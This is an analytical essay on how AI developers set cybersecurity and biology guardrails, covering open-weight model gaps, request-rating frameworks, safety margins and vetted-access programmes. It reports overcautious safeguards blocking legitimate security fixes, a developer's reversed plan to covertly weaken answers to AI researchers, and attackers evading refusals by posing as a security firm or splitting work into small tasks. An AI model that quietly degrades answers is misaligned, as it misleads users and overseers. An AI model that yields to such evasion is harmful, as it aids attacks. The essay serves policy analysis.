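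Having many defenders also helps less if their fixes arrive late. Ament, Edelman and Barry found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in Firefox after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Finding more flaws doesn't by itself shorten that wait. Some of Saxe's other proposals would help during the wait, such as taking administrators' login pages off the open internet and requiring a second proof of identity.

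His argument is strongest for people who check their own code before release, because they can fix what they find and no attacker has a copy yet. The argument is weaker for an anonymous user who wants a working exploit for someone else's system.

### Defences closer to the harm

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an answer is harmful depends on circumstances the model isn't given. They conclude that defences belong mainly downstream, where an attacker would have to use the answer, rather than in the model itself.

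Phishing shows how strong this objection is. A model asked to write a persuasive email receives only the request, while the email provider can see the sender's address, the link and perhaps thousands of near-identical copies, and the bank can see the payment. The provider and the bank can also stop scams written by hand or with an open-weight model, whereas a guardrail in one company's model affects only the scams written with that model.

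Anderljung and Hazell agree that developers often lack the context to judge harm, and that a filter for phishing would also catch marketing emails. They also describe a defence added outside the model. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added checks such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. These checks apply to automated comments whichever model wrote them.

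Some harms have no good downstream defence. After someone releases a nerve agent in a station, for example, little remains except emergency medicine. For such harms, it makes sense to act earlier, on the design, the ingredients or the equipment.

A developer can also get more context than one request provides by looking at what an account does over weeks. Some measures developers can take also make downstream defences work better. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping records that police with a warrant could match to a harmful text, or marking images so that social networks can recognise them. These measures barely affect what honest people can do with a model, though the records raise privacy concerns and people can remove many marks.

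Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a good reason to rely on banks and email providers to stop fraud, but not to leave out guardrails against weapons that could kill thousands of people.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models raise the hardest objection to guardrails. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, blocking his request on a closed one achieves almost nothing. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) drew that conclusion about Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

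Trained refusals are a weak obstacle on open-weight models. NTIA cites a 2023 study in which researchers removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Often a model has few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, attempted offensive operations despite its safeguards.

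How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap between open and closed models is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October 2026. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short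 tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks.

| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so small differences between them don't show a trend. Someone designing a cyber guardrail should use the cyber figures, since a model can catch up in general ability before it catches up in hacking. Price also matters. According to AISI, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far.

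### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model can still install a guardrail before release. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

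| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks in the uncut version to 19% in the released one. But the released model still solved far more tasks than Kimi K3, and the cuts gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Attackers could also download DeepSeek's model instead, which solved 85.7% of the tasks, so on this test the removal denied them the difference between that and the uncut version's 90.5%.

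Honest users seem to lose little. Moonshot reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It gave no programming score for the uncut version, so the size of the loss isn't known. Defenders also lost some help with building exploits.

Outside tests make the removal look less successful. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model matched Anthropic's restricted June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, so the release did extend what was freely available, at least for long attacks. Those attacks may depend more on general planning and programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*,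 adds that the model refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

Other people can also add back training data that a developer leaves out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by NTIA, says that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open biology model, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Removing training data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't permanently prevent it.

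### What a few months are worth

If open models catch up in about half a year, a guardrail on a closed model's hacking skills can only delay attackers. The value of that delay depends mostly on how defenders use it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model can find a large set of flaws that would take defenders eight months to repair, and that attackers with such a model would cause $100 million of damage a month until the repairs are done. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the damage comes to $800 million. If it gives only defenders access, and an equally capable open model arrives five months later, three months of repairs remain and attackers cause $300 million of damage. But if the developer withholds the model from everyone, the repairs start only when the open model arrives, so the damage is still $800 million but begins five months later.

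In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that Project Glasswing's limited release let trusted defenders start finding flaws before malicious actors had access to a similar model. They write for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction worked. By late September, malicious actors had access to such a model, GLM-5.3. Defenders did get a head start, but by then they had fixed only a small part of what they had found.

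A delay is worth less when there is no flaw to fix. No software update can stop people from being fooled by a convincing fake voice, so a few months help only if banks and phone companies use them to improve their checks. For biological weapons, the most helpful preparations, such as new vaccines, can take years. A delay might still prevent an attack if the would-be attacker gives up or gets caught in the meantime.

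Before restricting a capability, a designer should decide who will use the time gained by the restriction and for what. The designer should also set a condition for reviewing the restriction, such as an open-weight model matching the closed one on the relevant skill. At that point the closed model provides less uplift, and the developer needs to reassess whether the restriction is justified.

The uplift may not fall to zero. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for an ordinary computer to run. A criminal group can rent the hardware, but a teenager who wants to break into his school's network may look for an easier tool. A guardrail on a popular chatbot can still stop the teenager even when it no longer hinders the group.

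## Drawing the line between allowed and blocked requests

A developer that restricts a capability usually wants to block only some of the requests involving it, and it can easily block the wrong ones. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer recounts asking Claude Code for easy ways to make their own product more secure. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from finishing the job. Yet Anthropic lists fixing known flaws among the harmless uses it doesn't intend to block.

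A developer can decide whether to allow a request based on its topic, the user's stated purpose, the technical work involved, or the setting in which the model would act.

### Blocking a whole topic

A block on a whole topic is quick to build, and users can't get around it by giving a good reason for their request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could have significantly helped someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

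The block also stopped people who wanted to understand a blood test or learn some biology. It hurt researchers more, because work on a treatment often involves dangerous material. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier. A topic block can therefore be a reasonable stopgap when the possible harm is catastrophic and a better classifier is on the way. It would be a poor permanent rule for cybersecurity, where defenders have to discuss attacks every day.

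Topic rules can also miss harmful requests that sound ordinary. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instructions for updating a hospital's backup power system. Most of the instructions are routine maintenance, but one would delay emergency power under certain conditions, which could kill patients.

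### Relying on stated intent

A user's stated reason for a request can help the model decide whether to allow it. If a user says he wants to rob his employer, the model has a good reason to refuse. A respectable reason is much weaker evidence for allowing a request, because anyone can make one up. The GTG-1002 spies, for example, told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm.

Linder and colleagues show how much models rely on stated intent. They gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and clear the logs. All three refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other, although both requested the same actions. A rule based on stated intent therefore mainly stops attackers who admit what they are doing.

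### The Irregular framework

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Irregular, published an alternative in February 2026. They judge a request by its technical content, meaning what the model would actually do or explain if it complied. Experts rate each request on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the experts rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all |
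| Offensive risk | How much harm could result if the user meant harm | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Novice to expert with over ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

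The dimensions correspond roughly to the terms of the decision rule in the previous section. Contribution and complexity together indicate uplift, because a model adds most when it does a large share of a job that few people could do themselves. Offensive risk corresponds to the harm. Defensive benefit and frequency indicate what honest users would lose if the model blocked the request.

To build the framework, cybersecurity and AI safety experts wrote requests that ranged from harmless to plainly malicious and rated them on a trial set of dimensions. They then looked for counterexamples, pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. Each counterexample led them to add or redefine a dimension, and they dropped dimensions that didn't help separate such pairs. They stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples.

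The experts ignored stated intent because a model can't reliably work out a user's real purpose from the request. Instead, they used how often honest users make a request as a weak sign of intent. A request that honest users almost never make is somewhat more suspicious, though many legitimate jobs, such as installing a new security certificate, are also rare.

Ignoring intent completely seems too strict to me as a rule for a finished product, since it would also discard a confession.

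A designer could rate the content this way and still treat a stated plan to harm someone as a separate reason to refuse.

### A code scan in four steps

Linder and colleagues illustrate the contribution dimension with a request to scan a private codebase, which grows more dangerous as the user asks for more:

| What the user asks for | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused code | None or almost none |
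| Find common security flaws | Minimal |
| Also write exploits for any flaws | Meaningful |
| Also find other systems to attack and use the exploits on them | Full or nearly full |

Requests ranging from a scan for security flaws to a full attack involve much the same topic, and the user could give the same reason for each, but they leave an attacker with different amounts of work. After a scan, he still has to work out how to exploit the flaws, find a target and break in. If the model does all of this, he has little left to do.

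A developer can easily decide to allow requests to find syntax errors, which everyone needs to do, and to block requests to attack strangers' systems, which hardly any defender needs to do. Requests to write exploits are harder to decide on, because defenders often need exploits too, to test whether a flaw is a real threat. A flaw that looks serious may depend on a rare configuration or be impossible to reach, according to InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). Blocking exploits for everyone therefore makes it harder for defenders to decide what to fix first.

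### From ratings to a decision

Where the line should be depends on how much risk an organisation will accept, so the five ratings don't determine it. Linder and colleagues therefore offer three example policies and recommend none of them. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block a request to review a company's DNS settings, which direct people to its website and email, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Yet they also found that the review would contribute almost nothing to an attack and bring a significant defensive benefit. The other two policies use all five ratings and would allow the request.

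The extra dimensions can also separate requests that look nearly identical. Two users might want a program to start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both requests in the same class. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as common, fairly simple and low-risk. The Cisco request is less common and needs an expert, and its risk is higher partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders.

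The ratings are still expert opinions. The experts disagreed, for instance, about how much experience one kind of data extraction requires. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and suggest using data on real requests instead. They also rated everything by hand. A product with millions of users would need a classifier to do this, which would add its own errors.

### When harmless requests add up

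The framework's most serious limit is that it rates each request separately, so it can miss attackers who split their work into small tasks, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Linder and colleagues accept that judging single requests is necessary but not sufficient against such attacks.

To catch abuse spread over several requests, a developer has to examine the requests together, which usually means keeping records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic retains data from these models for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to detect this kind of abuse. The company says it won't use the data to train new models and that it logs all human access. Even so, customers who send confidential code have to trust Anthropic with a copy for a month. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models may still escape notice.

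### Looking at where an agent is working

An agent, a model that can act on other systems as well as answer questions, can also get information by examining the system it has been told to work on. This matters because an action that is harmless on a practice server could be a crime on a hospital's network.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, propose that an agent should investigate its target before deciding whether to help with a security test. They sort targets into three groups:

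- **Always refuse:** government, healthcare, power grids and transport, where an unauthorised test could cause catastrophic harm.
- **Always allow:** obvious practice targets, such as the servers used in hacking competitions.
- **Depends on context:** everything else, which includes most cybersecurity work.

In tests published in June 2026, agents' refusals depended more on the wording of the request than on the setting. A developer that wants its agents to take the setting into account therefore has to train and test them specifically for that.

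Even an agent that identifies its target correctly can't tell whether the user has permission to test it. When a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer asked Claude Code to test a login page, it refused because it couldn't verify the claim. That was the right response to an impostor, but Claude Code would also have refused a real engineer. Asking for documents doesn't solve this, since people can forge them.

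The "always refuse" group has a drawback too. Hospitals and power companies need security tests as much as anyone, and a fixed refusal would apply even to their own staff. Jones and colleagues present the groups as a starting point for policymakers, security professionals and developers to refine.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published its own way of sorting cyber requests in July 2026, when it made Fable 5 available again after a suspension. Its classifiers distinguish four categories:

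| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing cryptographic protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
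| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic classifies an activity mainly by comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Prohibited activities help attackers far more. Debugging malware and taking it apart require much of the same technical knowledge, but debugging is prohibited because it helps the malware work, while taking it apart is considered benign because it helps defenders recognise and stop it.

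The size of the harm also matters. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, to test their own systems. It still blocks these techniques because they could do a lot of damage and often appear in real attacks.

For high-risk dual use, the balance of benefit and harm depends on who is doing the work and whether they are authorised. A penetration tester and an intruder may both take over an administrator's account and move to other machines. The classifier can't distinguish their requests, so Fable 5 blocks both.

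These categories are easier to explain to users than five separate ratings, but they are coarser, since a single label covers everything from a student's exercise to an attack on a bank. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public model still had strong cyber and biology safeguards in November, while organisations could apply for the less restricted version.

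### Flaws that other models can't find

Anthropic classifies the search for flaws, unlike most other activities, by what other widely available models can do. It classes the search as low-risk if those models could find the flaw. Otherwise, it classes the search as high-risk and aims to block it. It also blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

If other models can also find a flaw, Fable 5 gives attackers little extra help, while defenders still benefit from fixing it. Anthropic adds that the security community has long believed that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

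The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Nobody knows which flaws a search will find until it finds them, so a classifier has to estimate their difficulty from the request and the model's work so far. Anthropic describes the flaws it wants to block as very complex and usually identifiable only by top experts. These may also be the flaws that defenders most need help with, because their existing tools will miss them.

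The line also has to move as other models improve. The strong results of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model described in the previous section, suggest that freely available models can now find more flaws. But those results came from attacks on simulated networks, so a developer would need to test flaw-finding separately before relaxing its rule. The rule also gives the least cautious developer some influence over the others, because once it releases a capability, they have less reason to block it.

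### How wide to make the safety margin

Any classifier makes mistakes near the line, so a developer may add a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request then has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are harmful. With invented figures, the developer's choices might look like this:

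| What the classifier blocks | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only requests that look clearly harmful | 30 | 50 |
| Ambiguous requests too | 10 | 400 |
| Probably harmless requests too (the safety margin) | 3 | 1,500 |

Blocking the ambiguous requests blocks 20 more harmful requests and 350 more legitimate ones, or about 18 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Adding the safety margin blocks another seven harmful requests and 1,100 legitimate ones, or about 157 for each. As the margin widens, it blocks more legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile to prevent the use of a biological weapon, but not to prevent the defacement of a website.

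Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Before restoring the model in July, it increased the margin again by adding a classifier meant to stop a reported jailbreak. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never mention security, so the share was probably much higher among those who work on it. SC Media noted public reports from security researchers that Fable 5 was blocking harmless cyber tasks.

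A block also does more harm when time is short. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams as they respond to attacks. Anthropic classes such work as benign, but a classifier can flag it because it involves malicious code and stolen passwords.

Moving the line reduces either false alarms or missed harmful requests, but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer has to make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic tried to do this in August by describing harmless biology in more detail, and reported that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Developers can tell whether such a change avoids the trade-off only if they measure missed harmful requests as well as the drop in false alarms.

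### What to do with a flagged request

A developer can respond to a flagged request with a refusal, a partial answer, a fallback or a pause for review. The choice affects how serious a mistake is.

**Refusal** is the clearest response, and the right one when almost any help would be dangerous. But it gives honest users no help. InternetUA reports that some security teams respond to refusals by switching to open-weight models on their own computers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks such policies push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open models.

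**A partial answer** leaves out the dangerous part. For the code scan, a model might explain a flaw and how to repair it without writing an exploit. Linder and colleagues suggest a related distinction between assisting and executing, under which a model could explain a security test but not run it. Partial answers suit people who only need to fix something, but are less useful to someone who has to prove that a flaw is serious. They can also be unpredictable. InternetUA reports complaints that the same request may get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days, even for users the developer has vetted.

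**A fallback** gives the user an answer from a weaker model. When Fable 5 launched, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August biology requests went to Opus 5. Suppose a refusal costs an honest user $5 worth of time and a fallback costs $1. The developer could then flag five times as many legitimate requests for the same total cost, so a fallback makes a wide safety margin easier to justify. A fallback also gives malicious users whatever help the weaker model provides, so that model needs its own guardrails. Part of techtipsy's problem was that the older model's guardrails also tried to block legitimate security work.

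**A pause for review** lets a person decide before anything happens. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an example in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch before anyone can apply it. This protects the customer from a bad patch but wouldn't stop a malicious customer, who could give the approval themselves. Preventing misuse would require a reviewer independent of the user, which is slower and lets a stranger read private work.

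Claude Security has another safeguard that doesn't depend on judging each request. Customers can't give the scanning model their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, though an attacker could still use a list of flaws to decide where to look. Anthropic intends the product only for code that customers own. This design lets a developer offer defenders some of a model's most dangerous skills without guessing what each of them intends.

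### Why users should know about a restriction

A developer can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the policy in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which sets out Anthropic's safety findings. Fable 5 would give less effective answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its cyber and biology restrictions, by contrast, were visible.

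Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give software that used the model a reason for each refusal.

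Restricting answers secretly makes each false positive much worse. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. If a developer secretly weakened answers to security requests, a hospital could install a poor patch and believe it was safe. Neither would know to try another tool or report the mistake, so the developer would also find it harder to correct its classifier. Anthropic's original reasoning still had some merit, because a visible restriction helps an attacker learn what triggers it. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

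The damage extends beyond the 0.03% because once users know that a developer secretly restricts some of a model's answers, they have reason to doubt any disappointing answer. The developer can avoid this by telling users when a restriction applies and its general category, without revealing exactly what triggered it.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, and Willison wanted the company to drop the category. Making the restriction visible didn't settle that dispute, but it let researchers see when the restriction affected their work. Likewise, when Claude abandoned the engineer's one-line fix, the block was infuriating but visible, so the engineer knew that the flaw was still there.

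## Deciding who gets fuller access

Fable 5 blocks penetration testing for everyone because its classifier can't distinguish a tester's request from an intruder's. If Anthropic knew who was asking, it could help the tester and still block the intruder. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run trusted access programmes based on this idea.

### Matching credentials to answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies. The question might come from a vaccine researcher, or from someone who has split a plan to help a virus evade the immune system into innocent-looking questions. A system that judges only the question's content has to help both or refuse both.

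Wybitul therefore wants developers to rely on evidence that is harder to fake than a stated purpose, such as proof of where someone works. The proposed system has three steps:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each requires.
2. A classifier checks whether the model's answer falls into one of the categories.
3. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials.

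Users would need no credentials for most questions. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity, they would need a work email address and confirmation from their institution, which an outside company would check. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

If the classifier is confident that an answer needs credentials, a user without them gets a refusal that explains how to qualify. In borderline cases, the model answers and the system keeps a record for review. This spares honest users some mistaken refusals, but an attacker whose questions stay borderline gets answers before anyone reviews them.

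Splitting a harmful plan into separate questions doesn't help an attacker much under this system, because each question about advanced virology still requires the credential. But for people without credentials, such as amateurs and some students, the system works much like a block on the whole topic.

Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. The developer would train a small part of the model only on a risky subject, along with a gate that switches that part on when an answer needs it. The gate would also trigger the credential check. This could remove the need for a separate, less capable classifier, but Wybitul acknowledges that the design still needs testing in large language models.

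Requiring a credential for fuller access can be very useful if it makes malicious users much rarer among the people admitted. Access controls don't fully solve the dual-use dilemma, though, because a credential shows where someone works but not what they will do with an answer.

### How vetting changes the decision

In the first invented case for the decision rule, one request in 10,000 for help with an industrial controller was malicious, which was enough to justify a restriction. Now suppose the developer vets some users, and only one in 1,000,000 of their requests is malicious:

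| Users | Malicious share | Expected harm per request | Benefit lost per blocked legitimate request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $5 | Restrict |
| Vetted | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $5 | Allow |

The model and the requests are the same, but the decision changes because malicious users are a hundred times rarer.

Vetting can be worthwhile even if it works less well than this. The two sides of the rule are equal when about one request in 20,000 is malicious, so in this case vetting only has to cut the malicious share by slightly more than half. But if a successful attack cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, each request from a vetted user would still cause $10 of expected harm, and the developer should restrict the help for vetted users too. This is a good reason to keep some activities off limits to everyone.

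Vetting some users also affects how much access everyone else should get. If most honest defenders move to vetted accounts, a larger share of the remaining requests for exploits will be malicious, and blocking those requests will hurt fewer honest people. This works only if honest defenders can get vetted.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Fable, the public version, has guardrails on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks some of these guardrails and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

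The two versions perform almost identically for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap is probably much larger for security testers and virologists, whose work the guardrails are most likely to block.

Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Much as Wybitul proposes, approval for one doesn't lift the guardrails of the other, so a security tester gets no extra help with biological viruses. The life sciences programme fills a serious gap, as Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

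The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Individuals and organisations that do defensive work | Organisations whose testers simulate attacks | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
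| **What Anthropic checks** | Identity, the applicant's security work and basic account security | Also evidence of testing experience, and stricter security that includes background checks | Also why Red Team Access isn't enough, in a review with the US government |
| **What it unlocks** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
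| **Maximum users** | No default limit | 75 | 25 |

Suppose a small penetration testing firm wants to use Claude to test an online retailer's network. It applies for Red Team Access and gives its legal name, address and registration number. A firm with a recognised accreditation, or recent credit for a published vulnerability, can use that as evidence of its experience. A firm with neither has to show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work.

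Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand is slowing reviews. The firm can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval to serve customers. The retailer then receives a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed, but can't use the model.

All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also prohibit any request that states a malicious intent, so a vetted user who admits to planning a crime should still get a refusal.

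The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how the tiers performed on 50 cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 5.5:

| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| Public | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards, so protection against work like this depends almost entirely on choosing the right users and monitoring them. Defense Access keeps most of the protection even if a malicious person gains access.

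### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026. The company's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes fewer restrictions for trusted users and an invite-only programme for researchers who needed more capable or permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised tests.

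Defenders continued to run into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. That month OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, with two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI now describes them as follows:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Approved adults and organisations | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals |
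| **What OpenAI checks** | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Stronger verification and access controls |
| **What it unlocks** | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on general models, including Astra |
| **What it still prohibits** | Unauthorised testing, malicious use, sharing or reselling access | The same |

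After an organisation is approved, the models respond as before until its administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Daybreak is also off by default for each user. This limits how many people have fuller access and makes accidental use less likely.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the company's own test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and made available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

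Blue made so little difference because it removed only the safeguards around the model. The model's own trained refusals still blocked nearly everything in this test. OpenAI had to train a different version to get past them, whereas Anthropic could unlock its test tasks by changing the safeguards on the same model. Blue can still help with ordinary defensive work, which this test wasn't designed to measure.

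Blue also doesn't yet reduce refusals on OpenAI's most capable models. In September, OpenAI said that Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced security work after an initial group of testers did. But its current rules still apply standard safeguards to Blue users of both Astra models.

OpenAI also places more restrictions on accounts it considers higher risk than on the general public. For these accounts, Astra refuses a broader range of potentially dangerous requests, and OpenAI's monitoring systems use more context. This makes sense under the decision rule because a larger share of these users are malicious. But the September announcement didn't explain what makes an account higher risk. An honest user whom OpenAI misjudges might never know why the model has become less helpful.

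### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting gives criminals a reason to steal vetted accounts. In the invented example, one in a million requests from vetted users was malicious. If thieves used stolen accounts to send another 99 malicious requests for every million, the share would return to about one in 10,000 and the expected harm to $10 per request.

Such thefts are realistic. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that stolen data includes session tokens and API keys for AI services. A session token shows a website that a user has already logged in, and an API key lets a program use an account. A thief with either may be able to get in without a password or second proof of identity.

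Both companies have responded with stricter account security. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, it accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key is not enough on its own. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace API keys at least every seven days, and bans them from 15 December 2026.

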